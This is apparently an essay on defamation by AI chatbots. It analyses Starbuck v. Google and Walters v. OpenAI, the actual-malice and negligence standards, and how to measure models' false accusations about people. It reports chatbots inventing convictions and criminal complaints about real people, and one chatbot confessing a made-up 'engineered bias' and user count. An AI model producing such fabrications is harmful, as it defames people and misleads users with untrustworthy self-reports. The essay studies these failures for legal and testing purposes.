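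The complaint is vague about the next 17 months. Starbuck then sent Google letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and its legal department received them. He is suing over 22 outputs that came after both letters, dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Google's AI allegedly stated that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Two outputs mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

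Accounts of the case sometimes confuse the two periods. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesman said that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company "addressed in 2023". That is hard to reconcile with the 22 outputs from 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Google could be liable for Bard's statements about the white supremacist and the execution. But Starbuck is not seeking damages for those statements, and offers his early complaints about them only as evidence of actual malice.

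Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on July 24, 2026 Adams refused, without finding Google liable. The test was very easy to pass, because in Delaware a complaint survives if the plaintiff could possibly succeed on the facts he alleges, while federal courts require his claim to be plausible. The plaintiff may also allege malice in general terms. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams analyzed the case on that assumption without deciding whether such claims are viable.

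The letters to the legal department are the most important evidence, although Adams had not seen them and did not know which statements they identified. She reasoned that they might have covered the same 22 accusations and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's outputs, and that those people might have done nothing even though they could have acted. If Starbuck can prove all of this through discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, it would support a finding of actual malice.

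Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers and not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams replied that no binding decision required Starbuck to notify the responsible people directly. He would eventually have to prove that those people acted with actual malice, but she was not convinced that the legal department could be excluded from them, especially as managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort". She was looking for people who could police the outputs rather than someone who had composed them. That fits the idea that responsibility follows from the authority to stop a statement, though she did not adopt it as a rule.

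The posts and emails of 2023 and 2024 are weaker evidence because they concerned an older product and different falsehoods. They survived partly because Google cited no binding decision that such complaints carry no weight. Adams also noted that Google had merged Bard into the current product, so the two might share a defamatory design. To rely heavily on the posts at trial, Starbuck would presumably have to show that someone responsible read them and that the same fault persisted.

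Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy ruled out malice, an argument the judge in *Walters* had partly accepted. But that judge had evidence of what the user saw, and Adams did not.

As of early December 2026, no later ruling or appeal was known. Starbuck still has to prove who at Google read his letters, what those people learned from them, and what they could have done. He might not have got this far under the federal test.

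### The chatbot's account of itself

Starbuck bases two of his allegations on the chatbot's own answers. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically, including him. He also says it told him that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly misrepresenting the truth. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company also told the court he had purposely misused its tools to make them hallucinate.

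Adams let both allegations stand. On the allegation of bias, she thought it possible that the chatbot had reviewed its own programming, found that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery.

That may be right under Delaware's pleading rules, but the admission is very weak evidence of what anyone at Google intended. A language model produces a likely continuation of the conversation, and a confession is likely after a user has spent an hour accusing it of political bias. The model can't consult records of the meetings in which people decided how to train it, or count other users' conversations, unless the deployer has connected it to that information. It can generate a seven-digit number of readers as easily as the date of an imaginary conviction.

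A simple check would be to ask the chatbot the same questions about 50 other people, including some whom no Google executive has ever heard of. If it also describes a plot against one of those unknown people, its account of a plot against Starbuck is not evidence of one. Even a consistent answer would not prove intent. If the model really did produce more false accusations against conservatives and could somehow detect this, the cause could be the text it was trained on, and the model would still have no way to determine whether anybody intended the result.

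The Volokh Conspiracy dismisses the chatbot's supposed admissions as red herrings that are not evidence of the facts. Volokh takes the other allegations more seriously, particularly that Google's executives and lawyers knew of the false statements and the company kept publishing them. Discovery should produce much better evidence about both of the chatbot's claims. Training instructions and internal messages could reveal any deliberate bias, and server logs might show how many people received the accusations.

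The chatbot's answers are good evidence only of what it outputs. If it repeats a false accusation against a particular person a month after the company received notice of that accusation, the company plainly has not fixed the problem.

### A single accusation or a class of them

After identifying the people whose knowledge counts, the plaintiff has to show what they knew. A notice may tell them that a particular accusation is false, but before one arrives they can usually know only how often the model is wrong. Volokh thinks it "highly unlikely" that a company will know at the design stage that its program will defame particular people (*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

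If a chatbot gives 10 million answers about people and 1% of them contain a false accusation, that makes 100,000 false accusations, and the developer can be practically certain that many more will follow. But any single answer has only a 1% chance of containing one, so the developer, like the foreman at the warehouse, has knowingly taken a risk without the awareness of probable falsity that *Garrison* requires.

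There is a catch in the arithmetic, because most answers about people accuse nobody of anything. A plaintiff whom the chatbot has called a thief will want to know how many of its accusations are false, not how many of its answers. If each answer contains at most one accusation, then

share of accusations that are false = share of answers with a false accusation ÷ share of answers with any accusation.

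If 2 million of the 10 million answers contain an accusation, 5% of the accusations are false. If only 150,000 do, two thirds are false. The error rate per answer is 1% in both cases, so a company that reports only that rate can hide a high rate of false accusations.

The rate can also differ greatly between query classes. Suppose the developer tests questions about the criminal records of county officials and finds that the model makes 5,000 accusations, of which 3,000 are false. (How to measure such a rate reliably is a separate problem.) The head of product reads the result and leaves the model as it is, and the model then tells a user that a county treasurer went to prison for fraud. The treasurer, who has never been to prison, could argue as follows:

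1. The head of product knew that 60% of the model's accusations against county officials were false.
2. She knew that it would go on making them.
3. She knew nothing that made the next accusation more trustworthy than the rest.
4. So she was aware that the next accusation, whoever it concerned, would probably be false.
5. She had the authority to stop it and did not.

If this is right, the treasurer can prove actual malice even though she had never heard of him.

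The company would attack the fourth step. *St. Amant* requires serious doubts about the truth of the defendant's "publication", which in that case was one accusation against one deputy sheriff. The head of product had doubts about the model, but she had no view about the treasurer and could not have doubted a sentence that did not yet exist. Volokh's comparison with bookstores gives this objection some support. A bookstore, whose employees did not write the books it sells, becomes liable once it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular publication is defamatory. Volokh would treat AI companies at least as strictly, but the knowledge he describes still concerns particular statements.

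The treasurer has a good reply. An editor might print readers' letters without opening them, even though he knows from experience that six in ten of the accusations in them are hoaxes. If one letter falsely accuses a school superintendent of theft, the editor seems to have had serious doubts about it despite never reading it, because he had the same doubts about every accusation he printed. If not reading were a complete defense, a publisher could escape liability under *St. Amant* by automating the last step before publication.

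A remark in *Walters*, which Adams quotes, also helps the treasurer. The Georgia judge noted that there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output "would probably be false". The words "would probably" could cover a prediction made before the output exists. But the judge was describing what the plaintiff's evidence lacked, and did not decide whether an error rate could supply it.

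A subtler objection is that every accusation belongs to many classes. The one against the treasurer is an accusation against a county official, an accusation of fraud, and an accusation in English. If 60% of accusations in the first class were false, 20% in the second and 5% in the third, a plaintiff could search after the event for the class with the worst figure. But actual malice depends on what the defendant believed at the time, so only classes that the company had measured, or otherwise knew about, should count. If the head of product knew of several, the most specific one matters most. If she had also known that accusations citing a court record were 95% accurate, and this one had cited such a record, she would have had reason to believe it.

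Courts are also wary of bare statistics, and hesitate to hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because it runs 80% of the buses in town. But the treasurer would use the 60% to show what the head of product believed, not to prove that the accusation was false, since the court records prove that. He needs clear and convincing evidence that she read and understood the test result, which an email might provide.

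The argument seems sound to me when the rate is well above half and the person with authority over the output knew it, but no court has accepted it yet. At 30%, it depends on how much doubt counts as "serious", which is unsettled. At 5% it fails, although the same test result could be excellent evidence of negligence.

Companies often have both kinds of knowledge in the same document. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) note that developers regularly red-team their models, deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs, including false accusations of serious misconduct. The paper asks whether such findings carry any liability risk in practice. Unless the red-team report names the treasurer, he can rely only on the class argument.

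A class of outputs can be as narrow as those about one person. The 22 outputs about Starbuck cover sexual assault, stalking, a shooting and false claims of military service, and his letters to Google may not have mentioned them all. But if the letters showed that the AI had made up almost every accusation against him, anyone who read and believed them would have expected the next accusation to be false too, even on a new subject.

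The amended complaint of James Keene, the author suing Google in Illinois, shows a limit of this reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene says he complained in May 2025 about the statement that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". He alleges that Google's AI summaries repeated the statement in June 2026, and in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If the right people at Google knew about his 2025 complaint, the repeated life sentence statement is strong evidence against the company. The 2025 complaint gave them much less reason to doubt the statement about drugs, unless they also knew that the summaries were generally unreliable about him.

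### Proposals to replace the subjective test

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would not make liability depend on what anyone believed. They compare an AI program to an agent who acts for someone else but has no intentions. In such cases, courts can ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intentions and apply an objective standard of conduct, as they do in negligence cases. For defamation by language models, Ayres and Balkin choose the objective standard. They think a court should treat the model as a potentially defective product, not as a reckless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care to reduce the risk. More generally, they argue that using a program in place of a human should not lower anyone's duty of care.

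This would make the county treasurer's case much simpler. He would not need to find out who read the test result, or argue whether a rate of 60% amounts to doubt about one sentence. He could win by showing that a reasonable developer would have tested the model and dealt with the problem. He might win even at a rate of 5%, if a cheap precaution would have prevented the accusation.

The proposal changes little for private figures, since most of them already need to prove only negligence. The dispute is about public figures, and Ayres and Balkin argue that the reasons for the actual malice rule do not apply to AI. Subjective tests protect people's liberty to speak and keep them from censoring themselves out of fear, but a program has no liberty and feels no fear. Ayres and Balkin also address the objection that listeners have rights too, answering that a newspaper that defames a senator with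 actual malice is liable even if its readers wanted the story.

But a lawsuit can still frighten the developer. If every senator can sue over a careless error, the easiest precaution is to make the model refuse questions about senators' misconduct, and voters would then lose true answers along with false ones. In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh adds that a program probably can't reliably tell public figures from private ones, so precautions meant to protect private people may also soften its answers about officials. He nevertheless calls negligence liability "a hard call" with much to be said on both sides.

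I also think the answer about listeners fails. Ayres and Balkin themselves write that the standard of First Amendment protection is generally the same whether it rests on speakers' rights or listeners' rights. If so, listeners' interest in a chatbot's answers about a senator supports actual malice, the test that applies to newspapers. The example of the malicious newspaper shows only that a defendant can lose under that test. A court can also examine the beliefs of the people who run a model, as it must under the bring-home requirement, even though the model has no intentions.

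Practical considerations still favor their proposal. Knowledge inside a large company is so scattered that the bring-home requirement may protect indefensible conduct. The public may also lose less when a chatbot stays silent than when a newspaper does. If a newspaper drops a story about a corrupt senator, its readers may never learn of the corruption, whereas a chatbot that declines to answer is usually withholding a summary of what others have published, and it could link to those sources instead. This second argument is weaker if people stop looking for information elsewhere.

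A state legislature could not adopt an objective test for public figures, because actual malice is a constitutional requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court would first have to abandon *Sullivan* or hold that it does not cover AI output. In the summer of 2026, the Court declined a chance to reconsider *Sullivan* when it refused to hear Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN. Techdirt reports, however, that Justice Thomas again criticized the actual malice standard.

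*Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes a compromise called "redistributed actual malice", which keeps *Sullivan* and divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Developers would face heightened liability once they had notice of a specific false output. Deployers would face a negligence standard that varies with context, so a company selling background checks would presumably need to take more care than one offering a story-writing tool. Users who pass on a model's output would still be judged by actual malice, adjusted for the well-known risk of hallucination.

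The rule for developers is close to existing law, because a developer that believes a notice and lets the accusation continue knows it is publishing a falsehood. The rule for deployers is harder to reconcile with the paper's aim of preserving *Sullivan*, because if it applies to public figures, a senator could recover from a deployer for mere carelessness. When one firm is both developer and deployer, as in Starbuck's case, the plaintiff would naturally sue it as the deployer.

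The proposal also makes a developer's liability depend on notice of a specific output. A developer that had received no complaint from the treasurer would apparently not face the heightened liability, even if it had measured a 60% error rate for accusations against county officials.

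## Measuring how often a model makes false statements about people

The 60% error rate in the county treasurer's case is a made-up figure. To measure a real rate, a developer has to ask its model thousands of questions about people and determine which answers are false. The results are a large part of what the developer knows when it releases the model. If a private figure sues for negligence, what a test would have revealed also matters, even if the developer never ran one.

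### Why errors about people are predictable

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also got the title and year of his doctoral dissertation wrong.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact that a model can't infer from anything else about a person, whereas it can learn spelling from patterns in other words. If the birthday was not in the training text, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

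Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen by adapting a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has seen only once. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species she has never seen. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the newer one also covers models that can answer "I don't know".

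The theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. W is the number of plausible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ, which is usually small, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. With a singleton rate of 20%, W = 364 wrong dates and N = 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% − δ.

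This applies to a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Hallucination is not inevitable, since a system that answered "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed database would never hallucinate.

The theorem also applies less well to accusations than to birthdays. Whether the treasurer has been to prison is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so the term 2/W equals 2 and the bound falls below zero. There is also a pattern to learn, because most treasurers have never been to prison and a model that always answered "no" would nearly always be right. The question "What did he go to prison for?" is more like the birthday question, because it prompts the model to pick one crime from many. So a developer can predict that its model will be unreliable about little-known people, but has to measure how often the errors are accusations.

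Further training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model that is 5% sure of a birthday loses nothing by guessing, so a developer that picks its models by accuracy alone rewards guesses.

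"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the minimum confidence the tester wants a model to have before it answers. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would earn it 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. For accusations, a developer might set t at 0.99, so that one false accusation cancels 99 true ones.

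### What existing tests measure

OpenAI's PersonQA benchmark consists of questions about publicly available facts about people. Its SimpleQA benchmark consists of short factual questions, each with a single right answer, on many subjects. The 2025 scores are now only of historical interest. Puneet Anand of the AI vendor AIMon, who compiled them from OpenAI's documents, lists PersonQA hallucination rates of 19% for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini that April. O4-mini answered 36% of the PersonQA questions correctly, so it apparently left about 16% unanswered. On SimpleQA it was right 20% of the time and wrong 79% of the time, so it hardly ever abstained.

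Neither test distinguishes between kinds of error. A wrong birthplace and an invented manslaughter conviction each count as one wrong answer.

FActScore comes closer to what users read. The tester asks the model for a person's biography, splits it into individual claims and checks each against Wikipedia. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two charts of the results. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. With search off, the error rates in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* range from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models. With search on, the rates in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* range from 1.0% to 5.7%, but that chart covers only five of the seven models, so search may not account for the whole difference.

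FActScore also gives every claim the same weight, so a biography with 39 true claims and one false claim of a murder conviction scores 97.5%. Because it relies on Wikipedia, it works only for people who have an article there. Google's newer factuality benchmark has the same limitation because it too uses Wikipedia as the standard of truth for what a model has memorized, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

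Some newer tests penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. The best known may be *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. When the test launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the fall of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, at 43. In the current, harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

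Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the list, answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves 9% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. For Fable 5.2 this is 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%.

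A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little and declines most questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. Both accuracy and hallucination rate are therefore needed to judge how a model behaves when it lacks the answer.

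AA-Omniscience would still be of limited use to the treasurer's lawyer because it has no separate category for questions about people. Its questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

### What current system cards report about people

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) no longer include PersonQA. OpenAI now reruns old ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, and counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra makes both kinds of error much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gives no separate result for statements about people.

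A test for defamation should count how often a model repeats a known error. But flagged conversations are a poor place to look for false accusations. If a user asks about a prospective landlord and the model falsely says he once set fire to a building, the user will probably believe it and have no reason to flag it, and the landlord isn't in the conversation to object.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, has a section on factual hallucinations but none on false statements about people. Mythos 5.1 abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is almost unchanged, but if the same pattern holds for questions about people, it will make false statements about more people.

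Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe the checks they ran before releasing the latest version of an open model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center. One check, run in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, tested for "private person defamation". They asked the model about a lawsuit that never took place and looked for biographies that identified a real private person but got the details wrong.

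The model refused most requests for biographies, and when it answered, it usually added a disclaimer or was too vague to identify anyone. It nearly always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team had chosen as a language with little training text. The team released the model anyway because it did better than other commonly used open models. The published results don't include rates or sample sizes, so nobody outside the project can tell how often the model failed in Serbian.

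A model may avoid defaming people simply because it has become reluctant to answer. On a separate set of prompts that sound risky but are often harmless, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% at the start of its assistant training and 81.5% at the end. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those prompts deserve a refusal and that only the trend is meaningful.

### Choosing the questions

Published research on false accusations against little-known people seems to consist mostly of reports of individual incidents, which can at least suggest what to ask a model in tests. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mayor whom ChatGPT accused of bribery, although he was the whistleblower, and a professor whom it accused of sexual misconduct, citing an article that doesn't exist. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT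 stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The mayor's case suggests that tests should ask the model about witnesses and whistleblowers, because their names appear in the training text next to other people's crimes.

The researcher Martin Monperrus, who does not consider himself a public figure, tested many models on his own biography. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, got two facts wrong, while a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that no widely known person had that name. He counts that answer as correct but unhelpful, though it is close to ideal for someone worried about defamation.

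A test for defamation could divide its questions along five lines.

| Division | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fame | Nationally known; locally known; barely documented; invented | A senator, a county treasurer, a dentist, a name with no owner |
| Kind of accusation | Violence; sexual misconduct; fraud or theft; professional misconduct; extremism | "Has she ever lost her license?" |
| Shared name | Yes; no | A dentist with the same name as a convicted arsonist |
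| Wording | Open; direct; leading | "Who is he?", "Does he have a criminal record?", "Why did he go to prison?" |
| Search | On; off | The same question in both settings |

The wording of a question also matters in court. Google has argued that Starbuck deliberately provoked the false answers about him. A developer could make a similar argument about any user who asks why an innocent man went to prison, but not about one who asks who the man is. Results for open and leading questions should therefore be kept separate. Leading questions still belong in the test, because people ask them in good faith after hearing a rumor. Anthropic already has a separate test for false premises in general. The contents list of its system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, places that test next to the ones for factual hallucinations.

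Search changes the kind of error to look for. With search on, the model no longer relies only on what it retained from training, and it may find an accurate report about an arsonist and attribute it to a dentist with the same name. If the product searches automatically only for some prompts, the tester should also run it that way, since that is how users will encounter it.

These divisions produce 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 240 query classes, and the Serbian result is a good reason to divide them by language as well. At 3,000 questions per class, the developer would have to check 720,000 answers even before adding languages. A more practical plan is to ask a few dozen questions in every class, then several thousand in the classes that seem to have high rates of false statements or that users ask about most. With 240 classes, some will show high rates by chance, so the follow-up should use new questions.

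### Defining the measures

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions about county officials. The model declines to answer 300. Of the 700 answers, 140 contain at least one false claim about the official, and 12 of those include a false accusation. Another 8 answers contain a true accusation. The developer then asks each of the 12 questions that drew a false accusation another 20 times.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
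|---|---|---|
| False-claim rate | Share of questions that draw at least one false claim about the person | 140/1,000 = 14% |
| False-accusation rate | Share of questions that draw a false accusation | 12/1,000 = 1.2% |
| False share of accusations | Answers with a false accusation ÷ answers with any accusation | 12/20 = 60% |
| Abstention rate | Share of questions the model declines or says it can't answer | 300/1,000 = 30% |
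| Repeatability | Share of repeat questions that draw the same falsehood | 84/240 = 35% |

The developer should state the denominator of each rate, since the model made false claims on 14% of all questions but 20% of the questions it answered.

The abstention rate needs to separate refusals to guess from failures to report documented facts. Users lose little when a model declines to guess whether a dentist has a criminal record, but they miss something true and important when it declines to mention a treasurer's well-documented fraud conviction. A test that includes only innocent people can't detect that omission, and a model that denied everything would get a perfect score.

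Including people with real convictions creates another problem, because the share of accusations that are false depends on how common convictions are in the test group. Suppose a model invents a conviction for 2% of the people who have none and correctly reports 90% of real convictions. If half of 1,000 test subjects have convictions, the model makes 10 false accusations and 450 true ones, so about 2% of its accusations are false. But if only 1% of the people users ask about have convictions, the model makes 198 false accusations and 90 true ones for every 10,000 people, so 69% of its accusations are false.

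The model behaves identically in both cases, but the treasurer's argument that the head of product had serious doubts would fail on the first figure and might succeed on the second. To find the real figure, a developer has to estimate who its users ask about. A plaintiff's expert who sees a reassuring 2% should ask which people the test covered.

Repeatability indicates how many people are likely to read the same falsehood. In the example, four of the 12 accusations might come back all 20 times, and the other eight only four times in total. Those four are the most urgent, since anyone who asks about those officials will probably read the accusation. The tester should start a new conversation each time and vary the wording, because a model may stop repeating a falsehood when the question changes slightly.

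### Establishing the truth

A tester can check a model's statements about a senator against news reports and court records, but if the statements are about a dentist whose name appears only in a professional directory, there may be nothing to check them against. Finding no conviction in the local court's files is good evidence that the dentist has none, but it isn't proof, since he could have been convicted in another state or under a former name.

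One solution is to recruit volunteers, who can supply facts about their lives and consent to a background check. Volunteers probably have fewer convictions than other people, but that hardly matters when the aim is to find false accusations. Another solution is to invent people. Any crime that a model attributes to an invented dentist is a fabrication, though the tester has to make sure that no real dentist has that name. Inventing people takes less work than recruiting them, but it can't reveal the errors that arise when a model has a little information about a real person and makes up the rest.

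For everyone else, the tester can label each accusation true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that a reasonable search found no basis for it. It seems best to report unsupported accusations separately and, for decisions about safety, to treat them as false. Leaving them out would exclude the people about whom the model is probably least reliable.

### Errors in the grading

Paying people to read 720,000 answers is too expensive, so another language model usually grades them, and it also makes mistakes. It may flag "there is no evidence that she committed fraud" as an accusation, or miss the accusation implied by saying that a man "left the school after complaints from parents".

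When false accusations are rare, even a good grader can greatly overstate their rate. Suppose 10,000 answers contain 10 false accusations. The grader catches 9 of them but also flags 0.5% of the harmless answers, or about 50. The measured rate is then 59 in 10,000, almost six times the true rate, and the developer has a damaging and inaccurate number on file. OpenAI reports a similar weakness in its GPT-5.6 system card, where the grader for fabricated facts has "lower precision", meaning that more of its flags are false alarms.

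Having people read all 59 flagged answers takes little effort and removes the false alarms. It doesn't find the accusations the grader missed, and reading a random sample of the other answers probably wouldn't either. The tester can instead insert, say, 200 known false accusations into ordinary answers and see how many the grader catches. If it catches 160, it misses about a fifth, and the tester should divide the number of confirmed accusations by 0.8 to correct for the misses.

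### What a clean result proves

A developer that asks 3,000 questions and finds no false accusations may be tempted to report that its model doesn't make them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

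If a model makes no false accusations in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%. If users ask 5 million such questions a month, a rate of 0.1% means 5,000 false accusations a month. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 5,000. To lower the bound to 50 a month, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a false accusation. If the test had found three false accusations in 3,000 trials, the bound would be about 0.26%, or 13,000 a month.

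The calculation also assumes a perfect grader. One that misses a fifth of false accusations raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.125%.

The independence of the trials matters more. Asking about 100 people 30 times each also produces 3,000 answers, but if a model makes no false statement about a particular dentist the first time, it will probably make none the other 29 times. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 100 trials, and the upper bound is about 3%. So a developer with a fixed budget usually learns more from asking about new people than from repeating questions, and can save repetition for accusations it has already found.

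The questions also have to resemble the ones people really ask, and a method OpenAI used before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol could help. OpenAI took past conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the results automatically. It was able to estimate rates as low as 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The same method could count how often a model accuses named people of wrongdoing, though someone would still have to check which accusations were false.

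### Averages and repeat tests

A developer who looks only at the average can miss a serious problem, even with a large and realistic sample. Suppose the 5 million monthly questions divide as follows.

| Query class | Questions a month | False-accusation rate | False accusations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 4,500,000 | 0.01% | 450 |
| Locally known people | 450,000 | 0.2% | 900 |
| Little-known people who share a name with a criminal | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 |
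| All | 5,000,000 | 0.077% | 3,850 |

The smallest class contains 1% of the questions but produces about two thirds of the false accusations, which the low overall rate of 0.077% does not show. In a sample of 3,000 questions that matched real use, only about 30 would come from that class, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that none of them would produce a false accusation. If the developer set aside 600 questions for the class, it would expect to find about 30 false accusations.

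If a developer suspects that its model makes false statements about some group of people more often than about others, but reports only the average rate, a jury might want an explanation. A developer that never considered people who share a name has a stronger defense against a public figure than against a private one, who can point out that Jeffery Battle's suit over Bing had already alerted the industry to the danger.

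A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding tool. A report that "GPT-5.6 Sol" passed a test is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the month. A newer model is also not always safer, as shown by the rise in PersonQA errors from GPT-4.5 to o4-mini.

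After every change to the model or its search, the developer should rerun a fixed set of questions to compare the results, and add some new ones in case its engineers have tuned the model to the old set. After the Norwegian man's case, ChatGPT began to search current news, which may well have corrected the story about him but also exposed it to errors about namesakes in the news. A search assistant's answers can also change when the developer has changed nothing. It may describe a dentist correctly on Monday, then call him an arsonist on Wednesday because a local newspaper reported on Tuesday that an arsonist with the same name had been arrested.

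## How much care is reasonable

A court cannot tell from a false-accusation rate of 0.077% alone whether the developer took reasonable care. The developer may have done everything the law requires if no known method could have lowered the rate, but it may be negligent if an inexpensive filter would have cut the rate by nine tenths. The court has to compare the developer's conduct with something, such as what other developers do, what a further precaution would have cost, or how a safer version of the product would have performed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge relied mainly on the practice of other developers, and only one side gave her evidence of it.

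### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued Washington State Attorney General Bob Ferguson over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun rights website and sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the complaint and wanted ChatGPT to summarize it. The version he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and little information about events after 2021.

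OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs. Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave only the complaint's web address. ChatGPT responded that it could not open documents online. When Riehl entered the address again, ChatGPT apologized and summarized a different lawsuit, in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled money from the foundation. He tried once more, and the summary named the embezzler as Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for over a decade. ChatGPT then generated the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a nonexistent case, using the case number of an unrelated one.

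Riehl called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the story was false. By then about an hour and a half had passed. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each re-entered Riehl's prompts word for word, but neither could get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation. Walters sued a month later.

In January 2024, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the case proceed without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, finding nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

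Her first ground was that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it to state "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its information ended in September 2021. OpenAI had warned him about errors in its terms of use and on the screen, and he had seen the chatbot give fictional answers before. According to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), Cason also cited expert testimony that Riehl had contributed to the error by the way he prompted ChatGPT and by choosing to ignore the warnings.

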